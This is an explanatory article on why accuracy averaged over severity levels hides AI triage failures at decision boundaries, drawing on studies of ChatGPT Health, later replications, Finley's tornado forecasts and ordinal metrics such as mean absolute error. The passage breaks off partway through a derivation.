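# Why accuracy averaged across severity levels hides failures at the decision boundaries

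## Severity levels, decision boundaries and averages

Many AI systems sort cases into ordered levels of severity. For example, a medical chatbot chooses between home care and the emergency department, and a content filter decides how harmful a post is. Evaluators usually start from headline accuracy, the share of all test cases to which the system gives exactly the level that human experts gave. Because this averages over all cases, it depends mostly on the common ones. A system can score well and still fail on the rarest and most serious level, or at the point on the scale where the right action changes.

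*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on written descriptions of patients. For each patient, the tool chose one of four recommendations: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. One patient was a 36-year-old with asthma, still wheezing after four uses of a rescue inhaler. The physicians who set the correct answers chose the emergency department, but in 28 of 32 responses the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. This error is one step on a four-step scale, but it could keep someone at home while their breathing fails.

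Researchers disagree about how well the case represents ordinary use. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the exam-style protocol, which forced a choice of one letter, produced the failures. Newer models may also do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave too low a level in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk scenarios. The January figures still illustrate the arithmetic, even if today's chatbots would score differently.

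### Levels and the boundaries between them

A scale with K ordered levels has K−1 boundaries between neighbouring levels, and each boundary amounts to a yes/no question. *Noncrossing Ordinal Classification* (2015) describes the three questions for four classes: the first separates class 1 from classes 2 to 4, the second separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and the third separates 1 to 3 from 4. On the triage scale, the questions are whether the patient needs a clinician at all, whether they need one within days, and whether it is an emergency.

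Separate classifiers trained on the K−1 questions can contradict each other. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) gives the example of one classifier rating an exam question no harder than middle school while the next rates it harder than high school. A system that outputs a single level avoids this problem, and an evaluator can derive all K−1 answers from that level.

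The scale guarantees the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) make this point in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification* with the scale that reviewers of scientific papers use, from strong accept to strong reject. Nobody can assume that each step on that scale marks the same difference in appreciation. Similarly, numbering the triage levels 1 to 4 does not make the step from home care to a routine appointment as large as the step from seeing a doctor tomorrow to calling an ambulance today.

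"Decision boundary" has another meaning in machine learning that is easy to confuse with this one. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a classifier's decision boundary as the set of inputs for which at least two classes tie for the highest predicted probability. That boundary is a surface in the model's input space, and training determines its position. Models built for ordered levels often have a simpler version. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes these models as computing one score for each input and dividing the range of scores into K intervals at K−1 learned thresholds.

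Below, "decision boundary" means the point between two adjacent severity levels where the action changes. This is the boundary that matters to a patient, and the people who wrote the scale chose where to put it. Every error on an ordered scale is a case that falls between where people drew a boundary and where the system in effect draws it. The asthma patient, for example, is on the emergency side of the physicians' boundary but on the other side of the model's.

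### Reference labels and the confusion matrix

Evaluators score a system against reference labels, which are the levels that human experts assigned to each case. In the ChatGPT Health test, three physicians assigned levels independently, using clinical guidelines. Reference labels are judgments, and they are least certain close to a boundary. The physicians accepted two adjacent levels for half of their 60 case descriptions. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had the same difficulty when they wrote rules for labelling patients' online messages. Many of their annotators' disagreements were about boundaries, such as the one between self-care and a scheduled visit.

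A confusion matrix compares the system's answers with the reference labels. For a four-level scale, it is a grid of 16 cells. Here the rows are the reference levels and the columns are the system's levels, both ordered from least to most serious. The four cells on the diagonal hold the correct answers. The six below it hold under-classifications, cases that the system placed at a lower level than their reference label (called under-triage in medicine). The six above it hold over-classifications, or over-triage. Some authors swap the rows and columns, which puts under-classifications above the diagonal and over-classifications below it, so readers have to check the layout first.

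Per-level recall is the share of cases truly at a level that the system assigns to that level. It equals the diagonal cell of the level's row divided by the row's total. The share of the system's "emergency" answers that are right is a different measure, calculated from a column. A system that calls every case an emergency has perfect recall on emergencies, but if emergencies are rare, nearly all its emergency answers are wrong.

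Errors at the two ends of the scale can go in only one direction. The emergency department is the highest level and home care is the lowest, so every error on a true emergency is an under-classification and every error on a true home-care case is an over-classification.

### Severe cases and severe errors

The severity of a case is its level on the scale, while the severity of an error is the harm that follows from it. Evaluators often measure an error by the number of levels it spans, which can badly misrepresent the harm. Zhou and Li, whose four levels closely match the ones above, define severe under-triage as a gap of at least two levels. On their test set, a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, recognised 11 of 26 emergencies, yet its rate of severe under-triage was zero. It placed all 15 missed emergencies exactly one level too low and recommended clinical review within 24–48 hours. The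 asthma patient received the same advice, so that error would not count as severe either.

The distance between the predicted level and the true level carries some information about how serious an error is. Amigó and colleagues note that reading a positive opinion as negative is a worse mistake than reading it as neutral. Similarly, sending an emergency patient home is worse than sending them to a doctor tomorrow. In each comparison, both errors start from the same true level and go in the same direction, so the order of the levels is enough to tell which is worse. The order is not enough to compare one-step errors at different places on the scale. When ChatGPT Health made errors on home-care cases, it mostly recommended a scheduled appointment, which is one step too high. That error leads to an unnecessary visit, while rating an emergency one step too low can be fatal.

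An extreme level differs from a boundary because it is a whole category at one end of the scale, and its cases vary in how close they are to the next level. A stroke with textbook symptoms is well inside the emergency level, and hardly any clinician would hesitate over it. An asthma attack that is slowly getting worse belongs to the same level but is close to its lower edge. A system could recognise every textbook emergency and still have poor recall on emergencies because it misses cases near that edge. Failures can also occur at a boundary that touches neither extreme, such as the one between seeing a doctor within weeks and seeing one within 24–48 hours, where a patient with a spreading infection may wait too long. Recall on the top level would not reveal that failure, because none of the affected patients belongs to that level.

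### What the headline averages

Headline accuracy and per-level recall stand in an exact relation. Let N be the number of test cases, nₖ the number whose reference label is level k, and cₖ the number of those that the system gets right. Then

headline accuracy = Σ cₖ / N = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ / nₖ)

The first factor in the last sum is the share of cases at level k, and the second is the recall at level k. Headline accuracy is therefore the average of the recalls, weighted by the case shares. The formula does not take the seriousness of a level into account.

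In the ChatGPT Health test, recall at the four severity levels, from home care up to emergency, was 35.2%, 93.0%, 76.9% and 48.4%. The table combines these figures with two invented case mixes. Each level's contribution is its share of cases multiplied by its recall, in percentage points.

| Reference level | Recall | Share, mix 1 | Contribution | Share, mix 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
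| Monitor at home | 35.2% | 10% | 3.52 | 50% | 17.60 |
| Doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 45% | 41.85 | 30% | 27.90 |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 43% | 33.07 | 18% | 13.84 |
| Emergency department now | 48.4% | 2% | 0.97 | 2% | 0.97 |
| **Headline accuracy** | | | **79.4** | | **60.3** |

With the first mix, the system's headline accuracy is 79.4%, although it misses more than half of the emergencies. If an update made it miss all of them, the headline would fall to 78.4%, a one-point drop that most readers would put down to noise. A small improvement in recall on "doctor within weeks", from 93.0 to 95.2%, would cancel that drop. A change in recall on one level moves the headline by that change multiplied by the level's share of cases. A level with 2% of the cases can therefore raise it by at most two points, and only if recall on that level rises from 0 to 100%.

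The same system scores 60.3% on the second mix because that mix contains more home-care cases, which the system handles badly, and fewer middling cases, which it handles well. Its accuracy is no worse at any severity level. Emergencies contribute 0.97 points in both columns, so the 19-point gap between the two overall scores doesn't reflect how well the system handles emergencies.

Medical statisticians know the two-level version of this relation well. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) gives accuracy as sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence), where sensitivity is recall on the sick, specificity is recall on the healthy, and prevalence is the share of people who are sick. In the paper's example, the exercise stress test for coronary disease correctly identifies about 60% of the sick and 91% of the healthy. Its accuracy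 falls as the disease becomes more common, from 89.4% when 5% of patients have it to 75.5% at a prevalence of 50% and 63.1% at 90%.

Whoever builds a test set also decides its case mix, deliberately or not. Grunau and Linn point out that when a study recruits people with known diagnoses, the proportion of sick people reflects budget, convenience and the availability of patients. The mix in AI benchmarks also depends on how cases are collected. Zhou and Li expected few emergencies in ordinary messages, so they used keywords to search for likely ones, and emergencies made up 8.7% of their 300 test cases. The search partly determined that percentage, and therefore any accuracy figure computed from the set. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, explains that accuracy estimates the chance of a correct prediction in one particular data set and depends on how common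 each class is there. Overall accuracy figures from different test sets are comparable only if the case mixes match, and a figure from a test set predicts accuracy in use only if the mix in use is similar.

Recall for each severity level is easier to compare across tests than overall accuracy, because it doesn't depend on what share of the cases are at that level. But it is still an average over the cases within the level. If the emergencies in one test are mostly strokes and those in another are mostly slow-developing asthma attacks, the same system can have different recall on emergencies in the two tests.

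### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known historical case comes from meteorology. From March to May 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools his results:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
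| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Of Finley's 2,803 tornado forecasts, 2,708 were right, or 96.6%. He correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a recall of 54.9%, and his recall on "no tornado" was 97.4%. Tornadoes made up only 1.8% of the cases, so correct tornado forecasts contributed one percentage point to the 96.6% accuracy, and correct "no tornado" forecasts contributed the other 95.6.

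Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert observed in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases. That is 1.6 percentage points higher than Finley's accuracy, even though this forecaster would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Finley did have skill. Ebert and Milne (2022) calculate in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that he made over 15 times as many correct tornado forecasts as would be expected from issuing the same number at random. They add that judging forecasters by accuracy gives them a reason to stop predicting rare events, even though missing a severe event is usually much worse than a false alarm.

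Finley's critics disagreed about where the fallacy lay. Gilbert thought it was the assumption that both kinds of forecast are equally difficult, and he proposed a score that subtracts the successes due to luck. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle objected in 1888 to "averaging the percentages of verification of heterogeneous classes of predictions" at all. He thought correcting for chance only made it harder to see that such a figure was worthless. Doolittle's argument is the stronger one for severity scales, because a score corrected for luck is still a single number in which gains on mild cases can offset losses on severe ones.

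A year later H. H. Clayton printed a full grid of forecasts against outcomes for the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, with separate entries for fair weather, cloud, three intensities of rain, and snow. He recommended the layout because readers could see at a glance where the forecasts succeeded and where they failed. In his grid, 106 of 154 forecasts, or 69%, named the right kind of weather. The forecasters correctly predicted 85 of 103 spells of fair weather and 2 of 10 snowfalls.

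## Breaking a headline figure down: the ChatGPT Health triage test

Ramaswamy and colleagues made the ChatGPT Health test as open to inspection as Clayton's grid. They released every patient description and response, along with tables that split the results by severity level, diagnosis and type of case, so readers can trace an overall figure back to individual patients.

### How the test worked

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, such as a sore throat, a growing mole and suspected appendicitis, across 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, making 60 patient descriptions, or vignettes. Each vignette appeared in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants combined four details: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether the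 patient quoted a friend's or relative's misleading opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as poor insurance.

Five researchers collected the responses through the ChatGPT website from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after the launch, using a new conversation for each one. At the time, the tool ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in its "thinking" mode. The prompt began like a patient's question about how urgently to act, then gave exam-like instructions. The tool had to use only the information in the message, choose one of the four recommendations by letter, from A (home monitoring) to D (the emergency department), explain its answer in at most 150 words, and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose even if it would normally ask the patient a question first.

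The reference labels were based on 85 guideline citations, and the three physicians agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect). The paper calls the 30 vignettes with a single accepted level clear cases. In the other 30, the borderline cases, either of two adjacent levels counts as correct.

Most of the 16 variations made little difference. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, although the data were too sparse to rule out a difference that would matter to patients. A friend's or relative's opinion had a significant effect only in borderline cases, where the share of responses that differed from the tool's usual answer rose from 3.3% to 13.3%.

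### From 81% to 48%

The table below gives the results by accepted level. The percentages come from the supplementary tables of Ramaswamy and colleagues, and the counts and the total are calculated from them.

| Accepted answer | Vignettes | Correct responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only (monitor at home) | 8 | 45 of 128 | 35.2% |
| B only (doctor within weeks) | 8 | 119 of 128 | 93.0% |
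| C only (doctor within 24–48 hours) | 10 | 123 of 160 | 76.9% |
| D only (emergency department now) | 4 | 31 of 64 | 48.4% |
| A or B | 2 | 32 of 32 | 100.0% |
| B or C | 4 | 48 of 64 | 75.0% |
| C or D | 24 | 382 of 384 | 99.5% |
| **All responses** | **60** | **780 of 960** | **81.3%** |

A single figure of 81% for the whole test would be accurate. But the tool was right in 318 of 480 responses (66.2%) on the clear cases alone, and in fewer than half of responses on clear emergencies.

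The 64 emergency responses are only 6.7% of the total, so the overall score would have been 78.0% if the tool had missed them all and 84.7% if it had caught them all.

### Cases that count as correct either way

Most of the gap between 81% and 66% comes from one row of the table, the 24 of 60 vignettes in which the physicians accepted both C and D. These patients had conditions such as suspected appendicitis, a possible blood clot in the leg, or a painful red eye with loss of vision. D is the top of the scale, so the tool could not rate these cases too high. It could fail only by telling the patient to wait weeks or stay at home, which it did in 2 of 384 responses.

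Cases that are this hard to fail make up 40% of the test and contribute 39.8 of the 81.3 percentage points in the overall score. Without them, the score is 398 of 576, or 69.1%. A program that answered C to every message would score 63.3% on the full test, because C is an accepted answer for 38 of the 60 vignettes. It would score 33.3% on the clear cases.

Accepting two answers is a reasonable way to score a case on which competent doctors differ. But averaging such cases with the rest is a problem, because a correct answer on them is much weaker evidence that the tool triages well. The scoring also ignores which of the two answers the tool gave. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when both C and D were acceptable, it chose C 72.7% of the time (279 responses, against 103 for D). If a health service decided that all these patients belong in the emergency department, the overall score would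 drop to 52.2% with the same answers. If it wanted C for all of them, the score would be 70.5%.

One borderline vignette also involved a serious failure that triage accuracy does not measure. A 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The tool answered C in all 32 responses, which all counted as correct. ChatGPT Health can also show a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without laboratory results, but in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal results. The team then tested more scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes.

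### Errors on both sides of the emergency boundary

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the results on clear cases as an inverted U, with high accuracy at the middle severity levels and low accuracy at both ends. They suggest that central tendency bias, a pull toward the middle answers, is a dominant cause. In the simplest version of that idea, the tool is biased against answering "emergency".

The tool made errors in both directions at the boundary between C and D, the emergency department level. It sent 33 of 64 clear emergencies down to C and 35 of 160 clear C cases up to D. Across the clear cases, it recommended the emergency department at least 66 times, compared with 64 in the physicians' labels, but fewer than half of those recommendations went to patients with emergencies. Healthcare Brew (2026), a trade publication, reported that the tool sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency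 room, but that is true only of the home-care cases.

A weaker tendency to choose the middle levels could still be part of the explanation. The tool rated 52% of emergencies too low and 22% of C cases too high, and in the borderline cases it favored C by nearly three to one. But avoidance of D cannot fully explain the errors.

The errors also cluster by patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues give results for each medical field, and nearly all the fields contain just one clear scenario, so readers can trace most errors to a specific scenario. Of the 35 C responses that went up to D, 22 concerned one patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face from Bell's palsy, a nerve problem that can look like a stroke. Another 11 came from two psychiatric scenarios, and by subtraction, the remaining 2 concerned a patient with chest pain on exertion.

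The home-care level is just as uneven. Recall on its four scenarios ranges from 59% for a sore throat to 3% for a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, whom the tool sent to a doctor in 31 of 32 responses. Across the four scenarios, the tool got 42 of 64 responses right when the message included test results, but only 3 of 64 when it did not. The 35.2% figure for home care averages over these conditions, and most people who consult a chatbot about a sore throat have no lab report to attach.

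### What the emergency figure rests on

The 48.4% for emergencies comes from four vignettes, which describe two patients in two versions each. One is the 36-year-old with asthma from the previous section. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The team later added four textbook emergencies.

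| Emergency | Missed, symptoms only | Missed, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection together | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The tool's recall was 12.5% on asthma and 84.4% on DKA. The published figure of 48.4% is the midpoint of the two, so it does not describe how the tool performed on either condition.

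In the asthma responses, the tool often identified the danger but then discounted it. It described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then cited his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the DKA responses that went wrong, it correctly named the condition but said an "early" or "mild" case could wait a day or two. All five of those DKA errors occurred when the message included the blood results that confirmed the diagnosis.

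Ramaswamy and colleagues added the textbook emergencies because a peer reviewer asked how many emergency vignettes there were. The peer review file shows that they tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery) on 27 January. All 128 responses were correct. They take this as a sign that the tool recognises classic presentations and fails where the emergency depends on how the illness is developing. That fits the data, but they ran this test more than two weeks after the main one and acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

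With the textbook cases included, recall on emergencies is 159 of 192, or 82.8%. The tool therefore missed about a sixth of emergencies across all six diagnoses, but about half across the two that remain when the textbook cases are excluded. Neither share estimates how often it would miss an emergency in ordinary use, because the scenarios are not a random sample of the emergencies that people bring to chatbots. The section on collecting severe cases discusses how many scenarios such an estimate would need.

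Press reports exaggerated the figure further. *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, an article in Pulse for British family doctors, stated at one point that the tool had under-triaged more than half of all cases, when it had under-triaged 46 of 960, or 4.8%. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the authors' own institution, Mount Sinai, was more careful and said that the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies well. But it also said that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians thought needed emergency care. The share is 17% when those cases include strokes and severe allergic reactions.

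### Objections from the reviewers and from OpenAI

In the second round of review, the reviewer who had asked about the emergency vignettes wrote that the main emergency figure covered only two conditions and that the tool looked better once the textbook cases were counted. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed and added a caveat that the failure might not extend to other acute illnesses. They had already conceded that four vignettes limit the precision of the estimate, but insisted that the failures were unambiguous and dangerous.

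The reviewer also objected to the number 960, arguing that the study had not really stress-tested the model 960 times because changing race, sex and circumstances hardly altered the answers. The authors agreed again. The 64 emergency responses came from four messages, each repeated with small changes, so they carry much less information than responses to 64 different patients would.

The reviewer also objected that real patients do not ask for a letter from A to D, and suggested letting the tool answer freely and sorting the answers into levels afterwards. The authors kept the forced letter because it makes scoring reproducible, and listed it as a limitation. They had tried no other wording. They had also examined whether the tool's stated confidence could warn users about its errors. Average confidence was 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the relation between confidence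 and correctness was no longer statistically significant once they compared responses to the same vignette.

A different reviewer doubted that people in a true emergency would consult a chatbot when they could call an ambulance. The authors replied that the tool is available at all hours and does not refuse such questions, and that OpenAI's own health benchmark, HealthBench, includes emergency referrals. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because a tool that misses emergencies when the information is complete and tidy is unlikely to do better with the muddled messages that patients send. This is plausible for a single message and reply, but a chatbot that can ask questions may be able to recover what the first message left out.

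OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context. It also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving the tool's safety before a wider release.

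### Changing the answer format

To test whether the exam-style prompt caused the failures, other researchers can keep the patients the same and change the form of the answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two such studies. It revises the paper cited in the previous section, which claimed that the format, "not model capability", produced the failures. The new title adds "only" because some results did not support that claim.

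The earlier study used 17 new scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered them both in the exam-style format and as free replies to messages written the way a patient would write. Two language models then assigned each free reply to a severity level. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% for the free replies.

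The clearest effect came from a new asthma vignette, where the researchers changed only the answer format and ran each version 25 times per model. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in prose, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

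This supports OpenAI's position less strongly than it appears to, because the patients were not the ones in the original test. The new DKA patient, for instance, had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, a much more obvious emergency than the original. The natural condition also removed the general instructions the models received in the exam condition, so the comparison of overall accuracy mixes two changes.

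Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore ran a second study on the 60 original vignettes, using one standard variant of each. Six models answered in four formats. A physician who had not seen the models' answers checked the patient-style messages against the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
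|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions, free reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free replies did worse this time, most clearly on emergencies. The table also shows how little overall accuracy can reveal. Removing the answer instructions from the original prompt lowered accuracy on matched responses by less than a percentage point, well within chance, but the miss rate on emergencies doubled. The patient-style message with a letter had the best accuracy of the four formats but slightly more missed emergencies than the original prompt. ChatGPT Health's published answers to the same 60 vignettes score 80.0%, close to the six models' average.

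Under the original prompt, the models sent the patient in the asthma vignette without test results to the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses, and they were right in all 36 responses to the other three emergency vignettes. When the models replied freely to patient-style messages, none of their 12 responses to this asthma vignette counted as an emergency recommendation. They also did worse on the diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) vignette without test results, where 3 or 6 of 12 responses were correct, depending on the judge.

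For DKA, the free replies that counted as misses typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if checking was impossible. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care, and the judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they recorded C. Across all 720 free replies to patient-style messages, 60% made more urgent care conditional on something the patient still had to find out or report, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A patient who follows such advice may reach the hospital in time, but one who doesn't own a ketone meter or misunderstands when to go may not. A test with one message and one reply cannot show which outcome would follow.

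### The dispute over the asthma label

The checking physician also audited 24 model replies, most of them chosen because they were hard to score. The physician did not agree with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ask whether that is the only defensible answer for someone who can still speak in full sentences after four doses of a rescue inhaler. They add that the vignettes without test results are the full ones with the measurements removed and the reference label unchanged. If a raised carbon dioxide level is part of what makes the case an emergency, a reader who never sees it has less reason to choose D.

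The headline figure depends heavily on the two asthma vignettes. If the one without test results is excluded, ChatGPT Health missed 18 of 48 emergency responses (37.5%). If both are excluded, it missed 5 of 32 (15.6%).

The original label is still better supported, at least for the version with test results. Three physicians agreed on it using published asthma guidelines, and Ramaswamy and colleagues explain that the combination of raised carbon dioxide, reduced airflow and low oxygen points to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health missed that version in 13 of 16 responses. The opposing view comes from one physician, who co-wrote the replication. In a follow-up on 15 contested replies, this physician's preferred level fell within the original study's accepted range only 6 times. The original labels may be too narrow, or this physician may judge urgency differently from most. An independent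 panel could settle the disagreement.

### What the replication cannot show

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge limits in their design. Each format produced a new set of replies, so when free replies score worse than letters, the study cannot establish whether the models gave different advice or the judges recorded similar advice at a lower level. The study shows that measured accuracy depends on the format, but not that the failures come from the format rather than from the models' abilities. Scoring was also uneven, since free replies passed through two judges and letters did not.

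The team also did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, where they work. Comparing their 17% with the original 52% therefore doesn't show that the failure has mostly vanished. They used only one variant of each vignette, and on those same four messages ChatGPT Health's published answers contain one miss, or 25%. The tool happened to answer D for the standard variant of the asthma vignette without test results and C for the other 15 variants, so a tester who had tried only the standard variants would have recorded that patient as a success.

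The effect of multiple choice also varies between models. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a companion study of smaller open models on the same vignettes, found that the multiple-choice format helped a model with 12 billion parameters and hurt one with 4 billion. Shuffling which letter stood for which recommendation returned the smaller model to its free-reply accuracy. A correction for this effect derived from one model may therefore be wrong for another.

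### Retests on later models

OpenAI has since changed its models. In June 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default in free ChatGPT, performed about as well as the company's frontier models on OpenAI's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). This overall result does not show whether the model would now send the asthma patient to hospital.

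The most direct retest is *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026). They could not repeat the test on ChatGPT Health because the January version is no longer accessible and OpenAI has not published its configuration. They gave the original vignettes to other models and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. Their main analysis excluded the C-or-D cases, leaving 64 emergency responses and 512 others. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of these emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Later models, including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, caught 94–100% of emergencies and raised false alarms in 12–28% of the other cases.

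Finley's problem appears in the same figures. ChatGPT Health was right about whether a case needed the emergency department in about 86% of the 576 cases, while a system that never recommended the emergency department would be right in 88.9%.

The improvement in recall is large and would be hard to explain by chance alone. Some of it may come from the question format, because a yes-or-no choice removes option C, which ChatGPT Health chose in all 33 of its misses. The original vignettes are also public, so later models may have been trained on them. The emergencies still involve the same two patients.

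Tests with other patients have had mixed results. The respiratory benchmark *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* is the closest to the asthma case. In its high-risk scenarios, the under-triage rates were 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Across all scenarios the rates were 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3%, so each model under-triaged more often when the patient was at high risk.

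Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found a pattern close to the reverse of the inverted U. They wrote 112 psychiatric vignettes with the help of a language model and asked 15 chatbots to choose among four levels, again labelled A to D. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours, so a forced choice among four letters does not by itself make chatbots miss emergencies. Their accuracy was lowest, at 19.6%, for patients who needed an assessment within a week, and 97.1% of all errors were recommendations that were too urgent.

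## Choosing a summary metric for ordered levels

A breakdown by level and by patient is the best way to understand one system, but someone comparing ten systems, or following one through monthly updates, usually wants a single number for each. That number is often plain accuracy. *Evaluation Methods for Ordinal Classification* (2009) objects that many authors report only accuracy, which does not account for how severe an error is. Researchers have proposed several alternatives for ordered levels, but most of them can hide a failure on the top level just as well.

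### Two models with the same accuracy

An invented test set for comparing the metrics has 1,000 cases on a four-level scale: 300 at level 1 (the least serious), 400 at level 2, 280 at level 3 and 20 at level 4. Models X and Y each get 800 cases right and miss the other 200 by one level. At levels 2 and 3, half of each model's errors are too high and half are too low.

| Reference level | X: 1 | X: 2 | X: 3 | X: 4 | Y: 1 | Y: 2 | Y: 3 | Y: 4 |
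|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (300 cases) | **240** | 60 | 0 | 0 | **240** | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (400 cases) | 41 | **318** | 41 | 0 | 33 | **334** | 33 | 0 |
| 3 (280 cases) | 0 | 28 | **224** | 28 | 0 | 28 | **224** | 28 |
| 4 (20 cases) | 0 | 0 | 2 | **18** | 0 | 0 | 18 | **2** |

Models X and Y have identical results at levels 1 and 3. Y gets 16 more cases right at level 2 and 16 fewer at level 4, so their overall accuracy is the same. But X finds 18 of the 20 cases at level 4, the most serious level, and Y finds only 2. If level 4 means the emergency department, a hospital would probably not consider the two models equally good.

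### Exact and within-one accuracy

In the formulas below, y is the reference level of a case, ŷ is the level the system gives it, and square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all N cases.

exact accuracy = (1/N) Σ [ŷ = y]

within-one accuracy = (1/N) Σ [|ŷ − y| ≤ 1]

Exact accuracy is 80% for both models. It counts an error of one level and an error of three levels as equally bad.

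Within-one accuracy is 100% for both. It suits scales on which neighbouring levels lead to the same action, or on which experts often differ by one level. On a severity scale, it counts every one-step error at a decision boundary as correct. For example, within-one accuracy was 100% on the clear emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test.

Within-one accuracy is also easy to inflate when the scale has few levels. A program that answered "level 2" to all 1,000 cases would score 98%. With three levels, a program that always chose the middle one would score 100%.

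### Mean absolute error as a count of boundaries

Mean absolute error is the average number of levels by which the system is off:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |ŷ − y|

Both models make 200 one-level errors in 1,000 cases, so both have a mean absolute error of 0.2. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort, 2014) notes that this measure is so common for ordered levels that some authors call it "the" ordinal regression loss. But subtracting one level from another makes no sense if the scale gives only an order, as *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification* (Frank and Hall, 2001) points out.

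The result of the subtraction does have an exact meaning, however, because it counts boundaries. Let boundary k be the one between level k and level k + 1. A case at level y is above y − 1 boundaries, so

y = 1 + Σₖ [y > k]

where the sum runs over the K − 1 boundaries. The same holds for ŷ, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

y − ŷ = Σₖ ([y > k] − [ŷ > k])

Suppose the system's level is too low. Any boundary that ŷ is above, y is above too, so those terms are 0. Each boundary between ŷ and y contributes 1, and the boundaries above both contribute 0. No term is negative, so nothing cancels out. If the system's level is too high, the same argument works with the signs reversed. In both cases

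|y − ŷ| = number of boundaries with y on one side and ŷ on the other

An emergency that a system sends to home care, for example, is on the wrong side of all three boundaries on a four-level scale. Averaging over all cases gives

mean absolute error = b₁ + b₂ + … + b₍K−1₎

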